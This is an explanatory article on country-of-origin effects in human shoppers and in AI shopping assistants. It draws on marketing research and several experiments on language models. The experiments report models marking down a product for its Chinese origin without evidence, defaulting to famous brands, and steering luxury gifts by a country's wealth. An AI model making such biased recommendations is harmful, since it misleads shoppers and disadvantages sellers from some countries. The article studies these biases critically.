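# Country-of-origin bias in AI shopping assistants: how a "made in" label changes a language model's verdict on a product

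## What an origin label says, and how language models come to read it

The country-of-origin effect is any change in how a product is evaluated, or whether it is chosen, that comes from information about its country. Marketing researchers have studied it in human shoppers since 1965. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now compare and recommend products, and sometimes buy them, which raises the question of whether they show the effect too.

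Two listings for an electric kettle (1.7 litres, steel body, two-year guarantee, 4.5 stars, €49) are identical except that one is labelled "Made in Germany" and the other "Made in China". If a model rates the German version 8.1 out of 10 and the Chinese version 7.4 (these numbers are invented), the gap of 0.7 could have several causes. The model may be using the label to estimate something the listing leaves out, such as how long the heating element lasts. It may be reproducing a prejudice common in its training text. It may be answering as a typical shopper would because someone asked it to. Or the gap may be noise, since a model often gives different answers to the same question.

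The reputation behind a label can also change. "Made in Germany" began as something close to a warning, because Britain introduced compulsory origin marks in 1887 to discourage its shoppers from buying German goods.

### Four kinds of origin

An origin label on a product or its listing gives the country where the product was made. People often confuse that country with the home countries of the brand, the designer and the seller. A kettle could have a Swedish brand, a Danish design studio, a Chinese factory and a Dutch marketplace seller, and its origin label would name China.

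| Fact | This kettle | What points to it in a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Place of manufacture | China | The "Made in China" line |
| Place of design | Denmark | Phrases such as "Danish design" |
| Brand origin (where the brand comes from or has its headquarters) | Sweden | Often nothing but the brand name |
| Seller's location | Netherlands | The seller's name and delivery details |

Swapping the label, as in the opening example, changes only the top row. Many studies of language models change something else, such as the brand's country or the user's country, which isn't a fact about the product. Their results don't necessarily apply to origin labels, because a model could favour Swedish brands even if a Chinese factory made no difference to its verdict. The iPhone's brand and design, for example, are American, but Foxconn assembles it in China, and key components come from Japan and South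 Korea. A finding that models favour American phone brands wouldn't show how they treat a phone with a Chinese label.

Deciding where a product was made can require a legal judgement. US customs rules define origin as the country of "manufacture, production, or growth", which is little help when parts from one place are assembled in another. *Customs Ruling of the Week* (2019), written by a trade-law firm, describes how US Customs and Border Protection decided the origin of a programmable robot called Misty II. The agency chose Hong Kong because it found the assembly there complex enough to turn the mechanical, electronic and plastic parts into a new article with its own name, character and use. A "Made in USA" claim has to meet a stricter standard ("all or virtually all" of the product), so two "made in" labels can describe quite different amounts of local work.

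A one-line origin label leaves out details that shoppers may care about. Chao (2001), in *The Moderating Effects Of Country Of Assembly, Country Of Parts*, tested reactions to televisions and stereos, treating the countries of assembly, parts and design separately. For products assembled in the United States, people were more willing to buy when the parts were American than when they were Mexican. A "Made in" line doesn't make that distinction, so a model that sees only the line has to infer where the parts and design came from.

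### Two jobs for the same model

A shopping assistant is a language model that recommends, compares or buys products for a real user. A simulated consumer is a language model told to answer as a human buyer would, usually for market research. A company might use one to predict how buyers would react to a new label or price without paying several hundred people to fill in a survey. The researcher often gives the model a persona, which is a description of a person (age, country, tastes) to adopt.

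The 0.7-point gap matters differently in each job. If a shopper asks an assistant which of two equally good kettles is better, the gap steers them away from a good product and perhaps towards a more expensive one. If the same bias occurs in millions of conversations, it moves sales from one country to another, although no shopper asked for that.

When a manufacturer uses the model to forecast demand, the model's scores should match those of a sample of real shoppers. If shoppers would also mark the Chinese kettle down by 0.7, the model is accurate, and a model that scored the two kettles equally would not be. If shoppers would mark it down by only 0.2, the model overstates the penalty. An assistant's scores should instead reflect the product itself and whatever the user has asked for. No single default behaviour can therefore be right for both uses, as long as people have origin preferences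 that the product doesn't justify.

The jobs are harder to separate in practice. If a shopper tells an assistant to avoid goods from a certain country, ranking those goods lower is good service. Experiments can also mix the jobs. A researcher who asks a model "How likely are you to buy this kettle?" hasn't made clear whether the model should judge the kettle or imitate a buyer, so a gap in the answers is hard to classify. It's worth checking a study's exact instructions before calling its result a bias.

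### How widely people use shopping assistants

In May 2026 Amazon built an AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default, so an ordinary query can bring up comparisons or suggestions from a language model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Users had to click an icon to open its predecessor, Rufus. The new assistant went to all US customers, with or without a Prime membership, according to PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026), and Rufus had already helped more than 300 million customers in 2025.

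By the end of October, Alexa for Shopping had had more than 400 million users over the previous twelve months, according to Amazon's quarterly results, cited by Constantin (2026) in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. This figure measures how many people the assistant reaches more than how much they rely on it. It presumably includes Rufus users, since the twelve months began before the May launch, and once the assistant is in the search bar, a person may "use" it just by searching.

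Use of AI assistants outside retailers' own sites is growing quickly from a low base. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites through links in AI services were up 91% from the previous Cyber Monday and were nearly fifteen times the level of two years before. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. Still, AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in a November analysis by the consultancy Bain & Co., cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Yet 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend, according to a National Retail Federation figure reported in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026).

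Far fewer people let the software do the buying. An assistant that places the order itself is usually called an agent. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that screens online orders for fraud, shows 197 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season, largely because the 2025 number was so small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so agents' share was roughly 0.05%.

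Agents also still make many mistakes. Wahba reports that when Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. At the end of 2026, then, any origin effect in these systems probably influences purchases mainly through advice that people read before buying for themselves.

### How the label reaches the model

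Suppose a shopper types "a good kettle under €60". Typically, the assistant's software searches a catalogue or the web for candidates and copies the results into the model's input, next to the shopper's request. The model writes its answer using that input and what it learned in training. Information about a country can enter at several points in this process.

The most obvious source is the listing text, where "Made in China" may appear in the title, bullet points or description, or not at all. US law requires most imported goods to carry a mark of origin on the article itself, but the rules for web pages can be looser. An online listing for a shirt need only state whether the shirt is made in the USA, imported, or both. A model cannot determine the country of origin from the word "Imported" alone.

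Many shops also publish structured product data, which consists of labelled fields that software can read without interpreting prose. Schema.org, a vocabulary many sites use for this, has separate fields for country of origin, country of assembly and country of last processing. These fields can give the model more exact information than most packaging does, but if the seller leaves them blank, it may get none. Forter advises merchants that agents choose from what they can read, including structured data, prices and stock. This is a vendor's advice to its customers, not an experimental result, but it fits how these systems work.

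Other agents use the shop's own pages much as a person would. Some of them work from screenshots, so the model has to recognise the label in an image. The model can miss the label entirely if China is mentioned only in small print in a photograph of the box, or under a "Specifications" tab that the agent never opens. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' own pages, and the other 20% used a commerce protocol, which gives the agent direct access to the store's checkout. Eleven weeks earlier, before Meta's agent Muse first appeared on the network, stores' pages had accounted for only 15%. Muse works through store pages and placed about half of all agent orders by late November. These figures describe how agents pay, so they are only a rough guide to how agents read, but they suggest that a test built around one route can go out of date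 within months.

Reviews are a messier source of origin information because they can combine the country with a judgment of the product. An assistant that retrieves customer comments may retrieve "typical cheap Chinese build" or "you can tell it's German". Changing the official label leaves these comments in place, so a listing marked "Made in Germany" could still have reviews that complain about Chinese build quality. The model's response to that contradictory listing would not be a clean measure of the label's effect.

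A model may infer a product's country from its brand, even without a label. Text about Bosch often mentions Germany, so a model trained on that text will connect the two, and it will still associate a Bosch kettle with Germany when the listing has no "Made in" line. If the listing says "Made in China", the model has information about two countries, one from the brand and one from the factory. An unlabelled listing is therefore a poor substitute for a product with no country association. Using an invented brand name helps, although even an invented name can sound German or Chinese.

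### The origin penalty

The origin penalty is the fall in a product's rating, or in its chance of being chosen, when only its origin label changes. Write $R(x, c)$ for the average rating that a model gives to listing $x$ with label $c$, taken over many repeated answers so that chance variation mostly cancels. The penalty for a Chinese label relative to a German one is

$$P = R(x, \text{Germany}) - R(x, \text{China}),$$

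which for the kettle is 8.1 − 7.4 = 0.7. If the model chooses among products instead of rating them, its chance of picking the kettle takes the place of the rating: 60% of trials with one label and 45% with the other makes a penalty of 15 percentage points. The number always depends on the comparison. A Chinese label might cost 0.7 points against a German one and nothing against a Vietnamese one, and a negative penalty is a premium.

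A penalty can be reasonable. If, to use invented numbers again, 15% of kettles from one country fail within three years, against 10% from another, and the listing doesn't mention reliability, it is reasonable to mark down the kettle from the first country. But if the listing also says that an independent laboratory tested this kettle and found a failure rate of 2%, the national average adds no information about its reliability, because the shopper is buying this kettle and not the average one. In symbols, a rater who can't see quality $q$ has to estimate $E[q \mid x, c]$, which may depend on the country $c$. Once the listing states $q$, the estimate is $q$ regardless of $c$.

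Researchers can gradually add detail to the listing and measure how the penalty changes. If the penalty shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, the model was mostly using the label to fill in missing information. If it stays at 0.7, the model is responding to something other than the quality the listing now describes.

The marketing paper *Removing Negative Country Images* makes a similar distinction for human shoppers, listing three ways they may use their image of a country. It can be a halo, when they don't know the product and infer its quality from what they think of the country. It can be a summary, when they condense their experience of that country's goods into one impression. Or it can be an attribute that they like or dislike in its own right, as they might a colour. Halo and summary are both ways of estimating quality, so good enough specifications should weaken them, but an attribute would still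 matter even with a perfect specification sheet.

A penalty that shrinks in this test shows that the model was using the country as a proxy for quality, but the proxy may have been badly wrong. The model might, for example, act as if Chinese kettles failed three times as often as they do. A penalty that doesn't shrink is also hard to interpret, because no real listing covers everything a buyer might care about, and a small remainder could reflect how loud the kettle is or how its handle feels. A shopper may also care about the country for reasons unrelated to quality, such as import duties, the distance to a repair centre, or working conditions in the factory. A model that weighs these for a shopper who has asked about them is doing what the shopper wants, but it's much less clear that it should weigh them when nobody has asked.

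## Experiments on human shoppers: how much a "made in" label matters to people

Schooler ran the first experiment on origin labels in 1965, in Guatemala. He had separate groups of students judge the same juice and the same piece of fabric, labeled as coming from Guatemala, Mexico, Costa Rica or El Salvador. Students scored the "Salvadoran" and "Costa Rican" goods lower than the "Guatemalan" and "Mexican" ones, and Schooler linked this to a general dislike of Salvadorans and Costa Ricans. Since only the label differed, the quality of the goods can't explain the gap. The same design works on a language model. In a label-swap test, a researcher gives the model one listing with different origin labels and compares its answers.

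Müller (2024), in *Product Origin and Consumer Perceptions*, showed people several personal care products one after another, marked either "Made in France" or "Made in China". People rated products with the French label higher. Müller had expected the effect to fade after the first product, because a label that appears on every product no longer makes any one of them stand out, but the results didn't support this. If anything, French-labelled products did better when shown third than when shown first. This is relevant to shopping assistants because they usually compare several products at once.

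Bilkey and Nes reviewed the research in 1982 and found that most studies had given participants a product's country of origin and almost no other information. That criticism still applies to much of the research. People who know only one fact about a product have little else to base a rating on, whereas shoppers in a real store also see the price, brand and guarantee, any of which could outweigh the label. Participants who see only the country may even guess what the experiment is testing and answer accordingly.

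### The size of the average effect

*A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects* (Peterson and Jolibert, 1995) pooled 1,520 effect sizes from 69 studies. Studies that told people only the product's country found larger effects than studies that also gave them other information. The average effect was .30 for judgements of quality or reliability and .19 for intentions to buy.

Their measure, omega-squared, estimates the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with the country. An effect of .30 therefore means that the country accounts for about 30% of the differences between ratings. It doesn't mean that a worse label costs 0.30 points or makes 30% of buyers leave. To translate it into an origin penalty, suppose that equal numbers of people rate a product under each of two labels. If $P$ is the gap between the two average ratings and $s$ is the standard deviation of ratings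 under the same label (roughly, how far a typical rating lies from the average), then

$$\omega^2 = \frac{(P/2)^2}{(P/2)^2 + s^2}.$$

An $\omega^2$ of .30 for quality corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, and .19 for intention to buy corresponds to just under 1. If kettle ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the penalties would be about 2 points for quality and 1.5 for intention to buy. The hypothetical 0.7-point gap between the German and Chinese kettles would correspond to an $\omega^2$ of only about .05. This conversion is rough because many experiments compared more than two countries, but it suggests that the average published effect is large.

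Comparing a model's omega-squared directly with these numbers would be misleading, because a model may give nearly the same rating each time it answers the same question. If its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.5, the same 0.7-point gap would produce an omega-squared of about .58. The model would look far more biased than people, even though it had marked the kettle down by the same amount. Penalties in rating points, chances of being chosen or money are safer to compare.

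The effects also varied widely between studies, and Peterson and Jolibert concluded that they were "only somewhat generalizable". People reacted more strongly to the country when they read a description of a product than when they saw the product itself. A language model nearly always works from a description, so the fairest human comparison is probably with people who did the same, and a model would have to show a larger effect to count as unusually biased. Effects were also larger on average in studies with larger samples, which is a little reassuring because one would expect the opposite if journals were mainly publishing chance results from small studies.

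Verlegh and Steenkamp (1999), in *A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research*, likewise found that the country affects perceived quality more than it affects attitudes or intentions to buy. Differences in economic development explained an important part of the effect. Professional buyers for companies reacted to origin as much as ordinary consumers did, though one might expect expertise to reduce the effect. Bilkey and Nes were right that studies exaggerate the effect when origin is the only cue, but identical products still received different ratings depending on their country of origin when people had other information about them, according to Verlegh's later summary of this work, *The Psychology of Country-of-Origin Effects* (2006).

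A shopper can think the Chinese kettle is slightly worse and still consider it the better buy at €49, which would explain why the label affects quality ratings more than purchases. Cheron and Propeck (1997), in *The Effects of the Country of Origin on the Evaluation of Products*, also found this gap between quality ratings and purchase intention, and listed the shop's prestige, the price and the warranty among the things that change the size of the effect. A good warranty presumably helps because it covers the risk that the label makes people worry about. Anyone comparing a model with people should therefore compare its scores out of ten with human quality ratings, and its choices between two priced kettles with human choices.

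### Four explanations and what they predict

Two of the main explanations for why a "made in" label affects shoppers are the halo, in which they judge a product's quality from their image of the country, and the summary, in which they judge it from their experience of the country's goods. Samiee, Leonidou and colleagues (2024) credit Han (1989) with this distinction in *Research on Country-of-Origin Perceptions*, a review of six decades of studies.

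Someone who has never used a Swiss coffee machine might expect it to be well engineered because the Swiss seem competent. This halo effect should be weaker for Swiss cheese, since engineering skill is little evidence of good food. In *Country-of-origin effects on consumer product evaluations*, Verlegh (2001) found that people who thought a country's inhabitants were competent had higher expectations of its technology but not of its food. Their image of the country's climate and landscape affected what they expected of its food but not of its technology.

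Tomatoes are a good example of the summary account. Germans used to call Dutch tomatoes "water bombs" and thought of Spanish ones as natural and ripened in the sun. In an experiment that Verlegh describes in the 2006 article, more than 700 German consumers saw advertisements for one or the other, and overall they rated the Spanish tomatoes higher. The gap was wider among people who paid less attention to the advertisement, as one would expect if people use the country as a shortcut. The low opinion of Dutch tomatoes probably came partly from eating them, but some of these people may only have heard the nickname, which would make their opinion closer to a halo effect. Summary and halo effects are hard to separate in practice.

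The tomato experiment also complicates the test of adding detail to a listing. When people read the Dutch advertisement attentively, more favourable claims made them rate the tomatoes lower, apparently because the country's poor reputation made the advertiser less believable. So if a seller adds "lasts ten years" to a Chinese kettle's listing and the penalty doesn't shrink, shoppers may still be using the label to judge quality but not believe the seller's claim. Adding a result from an independent laboratory would be a better test.

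The other two explanations concern feelings and loyalties more than quality. Consumer ethnocentrism, a concept that Shimp and Sharma introduced to this field in 1987, is the belief that buying foreign goods is wrong because it damages the domestic economy. Their questionnaire, the CETSCALE, measures how strongly people agree with statements like this, for example that Americans should avoid foreign products because they put Americans out of work. An American with a high score would prefer an American kettle to a German one without thinking that the German one works badly. Shimp and Sharma found that the belief was stronger in regions and industries where foreign competition threatened jobs.

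Ethnocentrism overlaps with judgments of quality, because ethnocentric shoppers also tend to rate domestic goods as better made. People also favour domestic products for reasons other than protecting jobs. Verlegh found a separate effect of national identification, meaning how much people's nationality matters to their sense of who they are. It mostly raised opinions of domestic goods, whereas ethnocentrism also lowered opinions of foreign ones. In some developing economies, shoppers prefer foreign goods, and studies in Turkey and India have found admiration for Western products.

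Animosity is hostility towards a particular country, usually because of a war, a political conflict or an economic dispute. Klein, Ettenson and Morris (1998) studied it in Nanjing, where Japanese troops massacred civilians in 1937. Residents who felt more hostile towards Japan were less willing to buy Japanese products, whatever they thought of the quality.

Byrne, Heiman and Just (2021), in *New Insights into Country of Origin Labeling (COOL)*, looked for such feelings in a more ordinary purchase. They asked 10,049 people in an online survey what they would pay for grapes from the United States, Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel or the Palestinian Authority. The amounts differed by country, in some cases along religious and political lines. Quality alone can't easily explain this, because a shopper's religion has no bearing on how good the grapes are. The amounts were also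 related to patriotism, nationalism, xenophobia and the belief that one should buy domestic products.

The explanations predict different choices, so a researcher can try to tell them apart by changing the test:

| Change to the test | Halo | Summary | Ethnocentrism | Animosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one foreign label for another | The country with the worse image loses | The country whose goods disappointed loses | Little changes | Only the resented country loses |
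| Add quality results that shoppers trust | Penalty shrinks | Penalty shrinks | Penalty mostly stays | Penalty stays |
| Recruit shoppers from another country | Similar penalty if they share the image | Depends on the goods they have used | Their own country's label now wins | Depends on their country's conflicts |
| Ask about quality instead of buying | Penalty stays | Penalty stays | Penalty may shrink | Penalty mostly disappears |

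The table describes pure cases, but real shoppers can have several of these motives at once. A single comparison does little to distinguish them. If American shoppers prefer an American kettle to a Chinese one, all four explanations fit. If they also prefer a German kettle to a Chinese one, ethnocentrism can't fully explain their preferences, but the other three explanations remain possible.

### What people say and what they buy

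Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings and stated intentions. Sales data from 2025 suggest that these can overstate how much the label affects what people buy.

In spring 2025, new tariffs made Americans worry about prices, and many searched Amazon for domestic goods. Searches for "Made in USA" and related terms doubled from the previous summer to more than 1.7 million a month in April and May, the retail consultancy Momentum Commerce found, according to Digiday's *On Amazon, the 'Made in USA' boom fizzles as price wins out* (2025). By July they were back to about the level of a year earlier. Purchases changed little. Products advertised as American made up about 1.4% of the top 100 bestsellers in Amazon's categories for two weeks in April, before falling back below 1%.

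Momentum Commerce sells advice to brands, so it has an interest in how they spend their marketing money. It recommended competing on price, discounts and availability instead of patriotism. Its numbers may well be right, but they are weaker evidence about preferences than they look. The firm counted origin claims in product titles, so it would have missed an American-made pan whose origin appeared only further down the page. More importantly, the bestseller share depends on what is for sale and at what price. If hardly any kettles are made in the United States and those few cost twice as much, a shopper who would pay 20% extra for one will still buy the Chinese kettle. Andrew Waber, the firm's director of market research, similarly suggested that people looked for American products, found them uncompetitive on price, and bought what they had planned to buy.

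In a survey of 3,000 American adults by the Conference Board, a business research group, the share who said the label made them more likely to buy a product was 18% lower than in 2022, Digiday reports. So the spike in searches didn't reflect a lasting change in what people said they wanted either.

A better test changes the label and keeps the product the same. Kong and Rao did this in *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, starting with four brands that removed the claim from their packages after a US Federal Trade Commission investigation. According to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*, weekly sales fell by 2% for Gorilla Glue, 6% for Loctite glues and nearly 20% for Tramontina cookware, while Gorilla Tape's sales declined gradually. These were real purchases, but the brands didn't lose the claim at random, and something else that happened around the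 same time could have contributed to the declines.

Kong and Rao therefore also ran more than 900 eBay auctions of American-made screen protectors for phones and watches, with and without the "Made in USA" claim. The protectors sold for 26 cents on average, and the claim added 7 cents. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, puts the increase at 28% in its summary, *Do "Made in USA" Claims Make a Difference in Marketing Results?* This is probably the cleanest evidence here that an origin label can change what people actually pay, as well as their stated preferences.

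The auctions don't show whether the claim would add closer to 28% or 7 cents to the price of a €49 kettle, which is the difference between almost €14 and practically nothing. Screen protectors were also often generic and unbranded, so buyers had little else to go on, and the label should matter most in those conditions. The eBay premium is compatible with the weak Amazon sales because an auction price depends on the highest bidders. A few buyers who care a lot about American manufacturing can raise it even if everyone else is indifferent, whereas a bestseller list reflects what large numbers of people buy.

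Human ratings, bids and purchases are therefore different benchmarks for a simulated consumer. A model that reproduces the average penalty from rating experiments could still badly overpredict how many sales a product loses because of a "made in China" label.

### What researchers still dispute

The 2024 review by Samiee and colleagues, published in the *Journal of International Business Studies*, covers 551 studies in 417 articles from 1962 to 2022. About 35% of the studies measured intentions to buy, 34% measured product evaluations, and only 4.7% looked at actual purchases, which helps explain why researchers still disagree about whether people use origin at all when they shop normally.

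Samiee and colleagues are fairly sceptical that country of origin matters much to shoppers. They argue that experiments and surveys draw attention to the country by mentioning it, whereas researchers observing people in shops have rarely seen them deliberately consider it. Many consumers don't know where products or brands come from, even products they own. Famous brands may be an exception. Verlegh asked 77 students in Rotterdam about fifteen of the world's most valuable brands, and more than 90% agreed on the country for ten of them. However, only 43% connected Samsung with Korea, and almost as many chose Japan.

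Other evidence suggests that shoppers do pay attention to origin. Müller cites an eye-tracking study in which about 81% of 35 participants noticed a "Made in" label on the product itself. People also react to the origin they believe a product has, even if they are wrong. Some shoppers who use the country in a decision later fail to mention it, so their answers about whether it mattered may be unreliable. When Samiee and colleagues surveyed leading researchers in the field, the 40 who replied tended to reject the idea that consumers ignore origin when buying.

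This dispute matters when comparing people with models. A shopper can overlook the label, but a model processes any "Made in China" label in the text it receives, so its situation is closer to a laboratory experiment than to a shop. A model could have the same bias against Chinese kettles as the average person and still steer more purchases away from them, because the average person often doesn't read the label.

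It's also unclear which consumers react most strongly to origin. American export managers told Samiee and colleagues that consumers in developed markets pay more attention to it, while some studies have found stronger reactions in developing countries, where a bad purchase costs people a larger part of their income and consumer protection is often weaker. Most of the research comes from rich countries, so the average human effect may be a poor guide to how shoppers in, say, Nigeria or Vietnam react. The studies draw on more than 100 theories, and researchers haven't settled the question on theoretical grounds either. Samiee and colleagues also found almost no research on how online shopping affects people's attitudes to products from international retail platforms.

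## Controlled experiments in which a shopping model is told a country

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a label-swap test on a shopping assistant, so there is no measurement to compare with the invented 0.7-point gap between the German and Chinese kettles. The true penalty could be larger or close to zero, and for some countries and products the label could raise the score.

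The test would be cheap to run, and researchers have run large experiments of almost the same form on other parts of a listing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one of them, and asked which to recommend. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase that exactly offsets the sentence's influence in this way is its price-equivalent. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. Their 113,472 trials covered claims about popularity, expert approval and scarcity, as well as different wordings of the same fact, but no claim about a country.

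Those two percentages would come to about €9.70 and €0.80 on a €49 kettle. An origin label is also one short line of text, so its effect could plausibly fall anywhere in that range.

Their control conditions suggest a pitfall for anyone who does run the test. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product whose description had an added neutral sentence 99% of the time, but making that product 2% more expensive cancelled the effect. A model might therefore prefer a kettle marked "Made in Germany" to an unmarked one partly because its description has an extra line. Giving the two kettles different country labels avoids this problem.

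Other experiments on shopping agents have also focused on cues other than origin. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied prices, ratings and persuasive nudges, and found that models were far more sensitive to these signals than people were. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents consistently penalised products tagged as sponsored and favoured those the platform endorsed, while their sensitivity to price and ratings differed sharply between models. If origin labels work like these cues, models may react to them more strongly than shoppers do, and a result for one model may not hold for another, though this is a guess by analogy.

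### The nearest thing to a label swap

The closest published observation came up by accident in *OptAgent*, for which Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) built simulated shoppers to judge search results on Etsy, an online marketplace. They tried giving one the persona of Michael, a 41-year-old software engineer who earns $150,000, buys durable, well-made things and looks for ethical brands when he can. The model then assessed what seems to have been an action figure. It wrote that the product was a direct match for Michael's search and affordable, with fast and free shipping, but that "its origin from China" might not suit his standards for ethical sourcing and quality.

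Michael's persona doesn't mention China or any other country. The model treated his general taste for quality as a reason to count a product's Chinese origin against it, apparently without evidence that the product was badly made. Handa and colleagues called this racial bias and stopped using personas in their system, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shopping assistant that remembers its user's tastes could conceivably make the same inference.

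This is only one example, and the researchers picked it because it illustrated a problem. They didn't show the model the same figure with another country's label, so it may have found fault with an American one too, since it also doubted that an action figure was durable enough for Michael. Nor did they report how often such comments appeared, or whether this one lowered the product's score. The model may not even have seen an origin label. The simulated shoppers received each product's title, description, image, price, reviews and shipping details, and "origin from China" could have come from the shipping details, in which case the model was reacting to the seller's location.

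Experiments that change only the label have been done with texts. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias – Until Source Is Revealed*, a University of Zurich news article, reports that language models judged identical texts differently depending on who they were told had written them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. It is less clear whether this bias extends to products, because a model may have learned reasons to distrust a country's authors, such as censorship, that don't apply to its products. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) comes closer to testing products, with a choice task that labels vaccines as coming from China or the United Kingdom, but there the models simulate human consumers rather than advise them.

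### Global and local brands

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) report a country-of-origin effect in product recommendations in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, but they varied the brand, the gift recipient's country and the buyer's country in their three experiments, never a product's label. They tested GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Developers have since replaced all four with far more capable systems, so the results show how models behaved in 2024.

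Their largest experiment used 8,728 fill-in-the-blank sentences. About three quarters of them named a brand, and the model chose a word for its products. For "Nike (a global brand)", for example, the options were "fashionable", "unfashionable" and "alright". The other sentences gave a word such as "unfashionable", and the model chose whether the shoes were from a global brand, a local brand or a "glocal" one, which sells worldwide but adapts to each market. The brand names came from 15 countries, and the researchers counted a brand as local if it had no showroom outside its own country.

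They measured the association with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that global brands tended to go with good words and local brands with bad ones, and zero means no such tendency. In a simpler version with one good word and one bad word, both chosen equally often overall, and equal numbers of global and local brands, a tau of 0.185 would mean that global brands got the good word about 59% of the time and local brands about 41%. A tau of 0.423 would mean about 71% and 29%.

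The first number in each cell below is for choosing a word given the brand, and the second is for choosing a brand given the word. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain (p above 0.05).

| Product type | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.228 / 0.566 | 0.070 / 0.445 | 0.111 / 0.058 | 0.045* / 0.546 |
| Clothing | 0.086 / 0.431 | 0.050 / 0.293 | 0.064 / 0.059 | 0.032* / 0.487 |
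| Drinks | 0.062 / 0.054* | 0.029* / 0.165 | 0.067 / 0.000* | 0.069 / 0.236 |
| Electronics | 0.358 / 0.679 | 0.112 / 0.293 | 0.092 / 0.034* | 0.077 / 0.586 |
| All | 0.185 / 0.423 | 0.065 / 0.294 | 0.082 / 0.037 | 0.055 / 0.490 |

All the overall correlations are positive, but most of those in the brand-to-word direction are small. GPT-4o had the strongest associations in that direction, especially for electronics, and drinks produced little effect in most models. Mistral's results are somewhat less reliable than the others because the researchers discarded 824 of its answers (about 9%) that didn't choose one of the options.

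A model could rate a small Nigerian shoe brand poorly simply because the name rarely appeared in its training data. To check this, Kamruzzaman and colleagues included 2,204 sentences without brand names, such as "The global brand shoes I had were BLANK". The bias persisted and was generally stronger without them. When GPT-4o had to choose a word, tau was 0.143 for sentences with brand names and 0.394 for those without.

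The difference seems to have been even greater when the models were given a word and asked to choose a brand. With named brands, GPT-4o had a tau of only 0.058, so most of its overall 0.423 must have come from sentences that offered just "a global brand" or "a local brand". Llama's correlation also fell, from 0.294 overall to 0.032 with names, although Mistral's stayed at 0.419. GPT-4o and Llama seem to have reacted to the words "global" and "local" much more than to actual companies. Bilkey and Nes similarly complained that participants in early research on human shoppers often had only one fact to go on.

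The named sentences can't isolate the effect of a country either. Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave a country for the local brands but not the global ones, so a model might compare "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)" with "Nike (a global brand)". Jmofs is less famous, the sentence describes it as local, and it is the only one with a country attached. Any of these could have made the model choose a worse word. Comparing Nigerian local brands with Swiss ones would be more informative, but it would still test where the brand is from, not where the product was made.

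### Fame breaks ties

In *Incumbent Advantage*, a more recent study of brand names in a setting closer to real shopping, Chu and Hou (2026) showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients. One had a well-known name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 valid trials.

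This preference was absolute when the products were otherwise equal, but a small advantage could offset it. In a direct comparison, an invented brand won half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7% lower. The models differed a lot. With the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude.

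The same pattern held for USB cables and batteries, where the known brands were Anker and Duracell. Anker, a Chinese company, was harder to beat than Duracell, an American one. The invented competitors had no stated nationality, so the experiment didn't test one country against another. But the result suggests that an association with China doesn't stop these models from defaulting to a brand they know, at least for cables.

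If an origin label works in the same way, it could decide every choice between two identical kettles but stop mattering once one costs €4 less. A label-swap test that used only identical listings would then find a penalty of up to 100 percentage points, which would greatly overstate the effect in a real shop, where listings nearly always differ in price or rating. The label's effect could also be harder to offset than a brand name's, because a model may treat the label as evidence about how the product was made.

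### Gifts for friends in rich and poor countries

Kamruzzaman and colleagues next asked the models to help choose gifts for two friends, one in a high-income country and one in a low-income country. They drew the countries from the 30 with the highest GDP per person and the 30 with the lowest. The model had to suggest a luxury or a non-luxury brand for each friend, and the researchers told it that it could suggest the same kind for both. The table shows how often each model suggested a luxury brand, averaged over the four product types.

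| Model | Luxury for the friend in the rich country | Luxury for the friend in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.2% | 11.8% |

The gap between the two friends is very large. The giver pays, so the friends' incomes don't limit what they can receive, and country was the only difference between the friends that the models were given. For drinks, Gemma suggested a luxury brand for the friend in the poorer country a little more often, 37% of the time.

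The form of the question probably exaggerated the gap. Presenting two friends and two kinds of brand together encourages a model to give each friend a different kind. Mistral's percentages add up to 100, as they would if it nearly always split the gifts this way. In the published wording, the rich country also comes before the poor one and the luxury brand before the non-luxury one, so a model that matched the two lists in order would look strongly biased. Asking about one friend at a time would show how much of the effect remains.

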